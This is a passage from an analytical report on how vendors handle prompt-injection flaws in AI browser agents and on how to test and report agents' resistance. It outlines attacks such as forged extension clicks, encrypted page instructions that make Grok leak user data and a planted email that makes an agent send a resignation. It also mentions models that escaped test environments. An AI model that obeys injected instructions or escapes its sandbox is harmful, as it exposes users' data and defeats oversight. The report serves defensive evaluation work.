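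| Comet | BioShocking | 20 October 2025 | June 2026 | "Closed / ignored" | No repair listed |
| ChatGPT Atlas | BioShocking | 30 October 2025 | June 2026 | Repaired it | Fixed, date not stated |
| Fellou, Genspark, Sigma | BioShocking | 30 October 2025 | June 2026 | None | No repair listed |
| Claude for Chrome | BioShocking | 26 January 2026 | June 2026 | Issued a patch | Patch failed |
| Claude for Chrome | Forged click from another extension | 21 May 2026 | July 2026 | Acknowledged next day, then closed the report | Still open on 14 July |
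| Grok | Encrypted instructions in a page | 3 June 2026 | 20 August 2026 | Acknowledged, with no timeline | Still worked on 19 August |

The table has large gaps. Chaikin and Sahib's second report gives no repair status for Comet or Fellou, and Willison (2025) wrote at the time that he couldn't tell whether the vendors had fixed anything. LayerX's dates show when it submitted each report, not when vendors made repairs, so OpenAI may have repaired Atlas within a week or after several months.

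BioShocking is still the most useful case for comparing vendors, because all six received much the same finding. One fixed the problem, another issued a patch that failed, and the other four either closed the report or never answered. The attack works only if a user asks the agent to play a game on the attacker's page, which may have made it seem less urgent.

### Claude for Chrome and Grok

The Claude for Chrome flaw is exploited through a second, malicious extension in the same browser, not through an injected web page. The malicious extension forges a click that starts one of nine tasks built into Anthropic's extension. Three of those tasks read the user's mail, documents or calendar. By default the user must approve the task, but in "Act without asking" mode there is no approval prompt.

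Anthropic had already narrowed this route after an earlier flaw, known as ClaudeBleed. In late April 2026 LayerX showed that the flaw let another extension give Claude any instruction, and it found Anthropic's first repair incomplete. In May Anthropic restricted outside callers to the nine fixed tasks. An attacker could no longer write the instruction but could still choose when a task ran.

When Manifold reported the forged click on 21 May, Anthropic acknowledged it within a day and then closed the report, saying that the earlier ClaudeBleed report already covered the problem and "remains open pending a complete fix". But Anthropic marked its internal report resolved before 9 June, and a month later the relevant code had not changed in eight releases. A report marked closed or resolved may therefore be poor evidence that the product has been fixed. Anyone who measured response times from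 a vendor's closed reports could count this flaw as repaired within weeks.

Manifold also reported a setting that could bypass the approval step if a future bug exposed it. Anthropic classed this as informative, saying the extension uses the setting only for tasks the user has already allowed to run unattended. That judgement is defensible for the present risk, but Manifold's proposed change would also have removed the future risk.

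The evidence for this case is better than for most because The Hacker News independently checked Manifold's finding. An extension's code sits on the user's own computer, so The Hacker News could download version 1.0.80, unpack it and find both problems still there. It also notes that Anthropic had patched a separate flaw earlier in the year that let any website send prompts to the extension. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counts Manifold's finding among four attacks on AI agents that research teams published within about ten days in July, one of which poisoned an agent's memory.

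Grok runs on xAI's servers, so outsiders can only check for a repair by trying the attack again. Adversa AI told xAI on 3 June that a page with encrypted instructions could make Grok send a user's name, rough location and conversation to an attacker. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no timeline, and it didn't answer follow-ups on 4 and 10 August. The attack still worked on 19 August, 77 days after the report, and Adversa AI published its findings the next day.

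Several outlets then described the flaw as unrepaired. SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (2026) and OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026), an AI incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, both rely on Adversa AI's account, so they don't independently confirm it. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reports that Grok was still leaking data at publication. These reports all date from the same few days, and xAI may have repaired the flaw since.

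Adversa AI also used encrypted text to make Google's Gemini produce forbidden content. It didn't report the attack because Google's disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks like this one. The attack's success rate on Gemini still fell sharply between June and August. Adversa AI doesn't know whether Google changed a filter, replaced the model or did both. A vendor can evidently weaken an attack without receiving a report, which leaves no response time to measure.

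### What vendors say

OpenAI describes a much faster repair process than most of these cases suggest, though much of it happens before outsiders are involved. In December 2025 it announced that its internal automated attacker had found a new class of injections against the agent in Atlas. In one demonstration, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on the attacks, strengthened the safeguards around it and shipped the update to all Atlas users.

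OpenAI calls this a "rapid response loop". It also uses records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions in the model's context, and it plans to add techniques seen in real attacks to the loop. But it doesn't say when it found the new class of attack or how long the repair took, so outsiders can't check that the loop is rapid. The progress OpenAI reports from its later attacker, GPT-Red, doesn't measure how fast it repairs a browser already in use.

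OpenAI also advises users to limit the damage an injection could do by running the agent logged out of their accounts, reading confirmation requests carefully and giving it narrow tasks. These precautions help even before a particular flaw is fixed. Some of them resemble Brave's recommendations to browser makers, and Sahib's own page, *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, says that OpenAI adopted several of those recommendations in Atlas.

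According to OpenAI, prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". If that is right, no vendor can permanently fix the whole class of attack, but it's still fair to ask how long a vendor takes to stop a particular technique after someone reports it.

Vendors decline reports of AI flaws for several reasons. In the policies that Piao and colleagues examined, eight vendors excluded some flaws for lack of demonstrable impact and seven because the behaviour was expected. Five cited attacks they couldn't reproduce, four cited low risk, and two said they couldn't patch the flaw. Jailbreaks were out of scope in eight of the 11 policies that mentioned them, but prompt injection was out of scope in only four of the 14 that mentioned it.

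Google excludes jailbreaks on the grounds that they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. The first reason holds for jailbreaks but doesn't apply to indirect injection, which harms a user who did nothing wrong.

The demand for reproducible attacks is harder to judge. It spares triage staff many reports about things a model did once. But an injection that works one time in twenty will usually fail when staff try it, even though an attacker who sent it to the agents of a thousand people would succeed about 50 times. Someone reporting an attack can help by giving the number of attempts as well as successes.

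Sometimes a repair would remove part of what makes the product useful. Callahan reports in Forkast that the security company Zenity demonstrated an attack against five AI browsers in August 2026, and that some vendors declined to patch it. Callahan traces the attack to a basic design choice. Ordinary browsers stop one website from reading another's data, but AI browsers weaken that separation so that their agents can work across sites. A vendor may reasonably keep that ability, but users should then know about the risk.

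### Are vendors slow to respond?

When LayerX's findings became public, about five to eight months after it had reported them to the vendors, five of the six products still had no working fix. That is well beyond the 90 days customary for ordinary software. Three of the vendors had not replied, while Anthropic and xAI had acknowledged the reports but left the flaws unrepaired. Perplexity's first fix for Comet, however, took two days.

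Most of the other cases ended too early to show much about repair speed. For a flaw that is still open, only a minimum repair time is known, which was 54 days for the forged click and 77 days for Grok. Both are within the 90-day disclosure norm. Adversa AI published 12 days before that period would have run out, and Brave published its two findings on Comet after 26 and 20 days. Early publication can be justified when users are at risk or a vendor has stopped answering, but it also means that more cases are recorded as unrepaired.

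The selection of cases is a bigger problem. Researchers have more reason to publish a flaw that still works than one the vendor has quietly repaired, because it makes a better story and there is more need to warn people about it. Suppose vendors promptly repair 80 of 100 reported flaws, and researchers publish half of the 20 open flaws but only a tenth of the repaired ones. The public would then see ten open flaws and eight repaired ones, so more than half of the published cases would be unrepaired, compared with a fifth of all reported flaws.

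Many researchers wait for a repair before they publish, which creates a bias in the other direction. In one such case, covered in The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026), the firm Forever Security showed that a malicious browser extension could take over the AI assistants in five products. Google repaired Chrome in early January 2026, about two months before the details came out, and Microsoft repaired Edge on 2 July, before the wider findings appeared in September. All five vendors paid a bounty. Perplexity paid $7,000, though it had closed or ignored LayerX's report, so even a single vendor's record depends on which report one looks at. Nobody knows how far the two biases cancel out.

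The people who judge the repairs also have commercial interests. Brave competes with Perplexity, and LayerX and Adversa AI sell protection against attacks like the ones they describe. That doesn't make their findings wrong, and Brave did credit Perplexity with a repair that later turned out to be incomplete. But the person who reported the flaw is often the only outsider who has tested the patch, and nobody else knows how many attempts they made.

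The evidence that first repairs tend to be incomplete is somewhat firmer. The cases above include seven flaws that a vendor is known to have tried to repair: Brave's first report on Comet, BioShocking in Atlas and in Claude for Chrome, ClaudeBleed, the earlier website flaw in Claude's extension, and Forever Security's findings in Chrome and Edge. In three of them, whoever reported the flaw found that the first repair didn't fully work. By comparison, Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes in ordinary software failed to remove the flaw completely. Seven hand-picked cases can't establish a rate, and a failed patch is more newsworthy than a good one. Still, one would expect a gap this wide if vendors tend to block the example they were sent and leave the technique open.

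Measuring repair speed properly would require a list of reports collected regardless of outcome, with a date for each stage. Ordinary software has something close to this. Lbath and colleagues followed about 1,400 coordinated disclosures and found that the time from report to fix had not noticeably changed, even as the number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026. No comparable public dataset appears to exist for injections against AI agents. The OECD's monitor instead logs incidents and hazards, and Piao and colleagues' collection covers policies.

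Wu and colleagues come nearest, because they reported flaws to all 67 vendors whose products they had tested and published the totals whatever the outcome. All four makers of agent frameworks acknowledged the risk, but only 18 of the 63 application makers did, so about a third of the vendors acknowledged it overall. The reports led to 16 CVE numbers, but those flaws were still unrepaired when the paper came out. Wu and colleagues don't say when they sent each report or when each vendor replied, so response times can't be calculated.

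## What a test before release can show

If first fixes often fail, a vendor has good reason to look for flaws before release. But a test covers only the attacks someone thought to try, so even a perfect result doesn't show that an agent will resist others. In January 2025 the US government published one of the earliest official accounts of how to test agents for injection, based on experiments by CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

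### The US government's experiments

CAISI's staff ran AgentDojo on the upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024, one of the models that had resisted the benchmark's attacks best. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using a random selection of AgentDojo's office tasks, and tested them on the rest. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time on those remaining tasks.

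Holding out some tasks was important because an attack can fit the tasks it was developed on so closely that it fails on all others. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, Slack and banking settings, so an attacker could probably prepare them without knowing much about the victim's agent.

This model had done much better on the known attacks than the previous version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That improvement was real, but a developer who tested only those attacks would not have found the 81%.

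CAISI also looked at five of the attacker's goals separately. In the mildest, the agent sends a harmless email to a stranger. In three others, it runs a malicious program, forwards a two-factor login code, or sends a personalised phishing email to everyone the user is meeting that day. In the worst, it emails out the user's five largest files, deletes the originals and demands a ransom. As noted earlier, the average success rate across these goals was 57% on one try and 80% over 25 tries. On one try, the success rates for some goals were far above the average and others far below.

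The malicious program was the most worrying attack because it often worked and lets an attacker launch many others. Stealing large amounts of data worked less often, but CAISI argues that developers should still take it seriously because it would do so much damage. An average weights the harmless email and the ransom equally, so a developer who blocked only the harmless email could lower the average by up to 20 points without making any user noticeably safer.

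### What repeated attempts do to a small rate

If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and attempts don't affect each other, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The lowest and highest rates per attempt in the 2025 Arena, 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, would then mean the following:

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | At least one success in 200 attempts | Attempts needed for even odds |
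|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 63% | 139 |
| 8.5% | 59% | Almost 100% | 8 |

On these assumptions, an attacker needs about 17 times as many attempts against the more resistant model. That is a large advantage for the defender if each attempt risks exposing the attacker, but a small one if the attacker can send thousands of emails for almost nothing.

Real attempts don't follow this formula, as CAISI's figures show. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, all 25 would fail less than one time in a billion, and the average success rate should have risen to almost 100%. It rose to only 80%, so in about a fifth of the cases the attack failed all 25 times. An attack is more likely than not to fail that many times in a row only if its chance of success per attempt is below about 2.7%. So the 57% must have been an average of cases where the attack usually worked and cases where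 it almost never did.

The Arena's results have the same pattern. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, an average of roughly 300 per scenario. If they had spread their attempts evenly and each attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, they would have beaten the model in about 29 of the 37 scenarios, but they beat it in 13. Uneven spreading may explain some of the difference, but much of it is probably because the successes clustered in scenarios where the model was weak.

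A pooled rate hides this clustering. Two invented agents, each tested in 40 scenarios with 200 independent attempts per scenario, can have the same one:

| Invented agent | Success rate by scenario | Pooled rate | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly weak everywhere | 0.5% in all 40 | 0.5% | About 25 |
| Very weak in two places | 10% in 2, 0% in 38 | 0.5% | 2 |

Most customers would be better off with the second agent. But a customer whose work resembles one of the two weak scenarios would be much worse off, because an attacker there needs only seven attempts to have an even chance of succeeding. If those two scenarios are the ones that involve payments, the second agent may be more dangerous overall.

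The pooled rate also depends on how the attacker uses its attempts. According to Reflection AI, Shade, the automated attacker that Gray Swan used on Beam, deliberately explores many approaches that lead nowhere, and each of them lowers the success rate per attempt without making the model any safer. Reflection therefore also reports a break rate, the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Like a fuzzer's score, the break rate should be reported with the number of attempts.

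### No successes in 300 trials

When no attack succeeds in a test, the true success rate may be above zero, and a simple calculation gives an upper limit for it.

If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If none of the 300 attacks in a test succeeds, the statistical rule of three puts the upper limit on the true success rate at about 1%, with 95% confidence. If the true rate were 1% or higher, a test of this size would record no successes at most about one time in 20.

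The upper limit on the attack success rate falls slowly as the test grows. A developer needs about 3,000 trials without a successful attack to lower it to 0.1%. To be confident that an attacker with 200 independent attempts has less than a 5% chance of getting through, the developer needs to show that the success rate per attempt is below about 0.026%. That takes about 11,700 trials without a successful attack.

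The rule assumes that the trials are independent, which they often aren't. Kimi K3 had no failures in the 949 cases of MirrorDojo, Reflection's version of AgentDojo, so the rule would put its true failure rate below about 0.3%. But those cases reuse the same 97 user tasks, and a weakness that appears only in one task will show up in several cases together or in none of them. The results are therefore weaker evidence than 949 independent trials would provide.

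When an adaptive fuzzer revises an injection 200 times against one scenario, each attempt depends on the earlier ones, so the whole search counts as one trial. Gray Swan's injection test of Beam had 85 scenarios. Even if Shade had failed in all of them, the upper limit on the share of such scenarios it could break would have been about 3.5%.

A more serious limitation is that the rule applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. Every MirrorDojo case used the same message template, so the test covered only one technique. Reflection itself warns that a score of 0.00% doesn't mean a zero failure rate against other attacks. On PromptArmor's benchmark, which used different attacks and longer tasks, Kimi K3 failed 31.4% of the time, about 100 times the limit the rule gives for MirrorDojo.

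More trials of the same kind wouldn't have helped. A developer can learn something about new techniques by withholding some from training, but each withheld technique counts as closer to one trial than to hundreds. To show that fewer than 10% of unseen techniques work, the developer would need about 30 withheld techniques and no successes. They would also have to be a random sample of the techniques attackers will invent later, and nobody can draw such a sample.

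(CaMeL's fixed plan is an exception, since its protection doesn't rest on a sample of attacks, but tests can still find bugs in the software.)

### What a release report should include

A developer's report on a new agent should describe the attacker first. Readers need to know whether the attacker could see the agent's reasoning, its tool calls or a detector's scores, whether it knew which guardrails were in place, and how many attempts it had. Reflection's report on Beam gives much of this information. It gives Shade's limit of 200 attempts per scenario, and says that Gray Swan trained the attacker against Claude models and put injections only in places that an outsider could reasonably reach.

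The report should list the kinds of attack technique in the test and mark those the developer kept out of training. Akhi's detector had a perfect score on familiar attacks, and a reader who saw only that score would have badly misjudged the detector.

Reports should give results for each scenario, or at least for each kind of harm, as CAISI recommends. Counts are better than percentages because "0 of 20" is weaker evidence than "0 of 2,000", although both are 0%.

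A test report should also make clear whether the test covered the bare model or the finished product. Reflection tested models inside Mirror, its own software for running agents, which shortens every tool output to 2,000 characters. It warns that its scores are therefore not directly comparable with public AgentDojo results. It also gives results with and without the defence prompt that ships with Mirror, so a company that uses Beam in other software can see how much protection it would lose without that prompt. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a public call for comments, CAISI asks what documentation from model developers would help the companies that build agents on their models. Developers could start by giving results for both the bare model and the full product.

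Tests need to report utility, the share of ordinary tasks an agent completes, alongside the attack success rate. Nemotron 3 Ultra had an attack success rate of only 1.2% on MirrorDojo, but it completed just 60.8% of the ordinary tasks there and 21.7% of those on MirrorDyn. Reflection notes that the low attack success rate is partly due to the model failing to act at all.

The developer should test again after each repair and publish the result with a date and version number. The number of attempts matters in a retest too, as Brave showed when it wrongly concluded that Comet had been fixed. If the developer retrained the model as part of the repair, it should repeat the whole test, because training against one attack can change how the model handles others or how well it does ordinary work.

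An invented report for a mail agent could fit all of this into a small table:

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Version 4.2 as shipped, with all guardrails on |
| Attacker | Sees tool calls but not reasoning, and revises its attacks over 200 attempts per scenario |
| Techniques | 12 kinds, 3 of them withheld from training |
| Scenarios broken | 9 of 60, including 2 that involve payments |
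| Broken by withheld techniques | 7 of the 9 |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 84% without an attack, 79% under attack |
| Retest after repair | 200 new attempts in each of the 9, of which 3 are still broken |

In the same test, 60 of 12,000 attempts might have succeeded, which the developer could truthfully advertise as a 0.5% attack success rate. A customer would learn much more from the table, which shows that this agent is weak against unfamiliar techniques and that the repair didn't fully work.

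### Cost, secrecy and false precision

Developers could reasonably object to the cost. The invented test needs 12,000 runs of the agent, plus 1,800 for the retest, which takes 230 hours at a minute per run. A large developer can spread the runs over many machines and finish overnight, but a small company that updates its agent every week may not be able to afford it. Skilled staff are expensive too, and CAISI's staff spent several days improving AgentDojo before they could rely on it.

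The size of a test should depend on how much harm the agent can do. An agent that makes payments needs a larger test than one that only summarises documents. A small test is acceptable if the developer reports how small it was.

Deciding what to keep secret is harder. Attackers can use a table of broken scenarios to decide where to concentrate, and a full description of the guardrails to prepare. In its call for comments, CAISI asks which disclosures could create new vulnerabilities if they became mandatory or public, and how companies could share them securely instead. Publishing the attacks would also spoil the test, since developers could then train on them, as many probably have with AgentDojo's standard message.

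Most of the useful information about a test is safe to publish. A developer can report the number of attempts, the kinds of harm and the utility figures without printing the injections. It can withhold details of an open flaw until the flaw is fixed, and give the attacks themselves only to an independent evaluator. To interpret the results, a customer needs to know, for example, that a mail agent was tested with 200 attempts against each scenario, and an attacker learns little from that number.

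Detailed figures can also look more exact than they are. Reflection gives one of Beam's rates as 3.10%, but a single case out of 949 changes the rate by about 0.1 percentage points, so the last digit adds no information. A customer could also read "below 1% at 95% confidence" as a promise about all attacks, when it covers only attacks like those in the test. A standard report might make this worse, because developers would start training their models to do well on it.

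This objection is a good argument against ranking agents by a single score, but a weaker one against publishing the details, which make the uncertainty easier to see.

### What governments ask for in December 2026

The US government's guidance on testing agents is voluntary. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), which CAISI launched in February, has three parts: support for industry-led standards, support for open protocols that let agents work together, and research. The research includes security evaluations that would help customers compare products. The initiative sets no minimum test and no maximum attack success rate. CAISI had asked for public comments only a month earlier, including on how to assess the security of a particular agent.

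In May, six agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), joint guidance for organisations that use agents. According to CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency and one of the six, the guidance recommends limiting what agents can access, monitoring them continuously and assessing their security regularly. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the assessments should include red teaming. The guidance also treats current evaluation methods as immature and tells organisations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. This advice is sensible because a clean test can prove little about new techniques.

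The most detailed US document is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST, NSA and CISA published in October. It lists ten practices for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents, including giving an agent only the access it needs, restricting its network connections to an approved list, and having both people and AI systems attack the controls before use. It also encourages companies to work with independent auditors, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026).

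All of these practices would help against injections, but the document is about control incidents, which it defines as cases where an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. A footnote explains that actions caused by a prompt injection count as instructed, because an attacker gave the instruction. A company could therefore follow the reporting advice and still leave successful injections out of its incident reports.

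Johnson links the document to a summer in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. Anyone who fuzzes agents therefore has to check the sandbox as well as the agent. The agencies advise using AI systems as red teamers only where an action outside the test's scope couldn't harm critical systems.

Less official test data is now reaching the public. CAISI has become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that the center has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The center still co-wrote the October practices, and in late November it asked for comments on a draft guide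 to another kind of evaluation, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). But customers have lost a source of independent comparisons, such as the one in which CAISI found that DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack than leading American ones.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to carry out adversarial testing and document it. A voluntary code of practice describes how providers can comply, and in many cases it calls for independent outside evaluators.

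However, this duty concerns large-scale risks. The code requires providers to always assess four of them: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A mail agent that forwards one user's documents to a stranger doesn't clearly fall under any of these. The duty also applies to the model's provider, while many of the guardrails described here are part of a product that another company builds around the model. Neither the Act nor the code sets a maximum attack success rate for prompt injection.

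Bug bounties on finished agents fill part of this gap, though no US guidance or EU rule described here requires them. One example is the three-week Gray Swan contest that Reflection is co-sponsoring. It offers large prizes, and Reflection calls it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind so far.

A bounty tests the whole product against people who can try any technique. Most bounties record only the attacks that worked, so they can't produce a success rate or an upper limit like the one from the rule of three, but they can be a good check on the test before release. The test was too narrow if most of the winning attacks use techniques the developer never tried, whereas the guardrails have a known weakness if most use techniques the developer had already tested.
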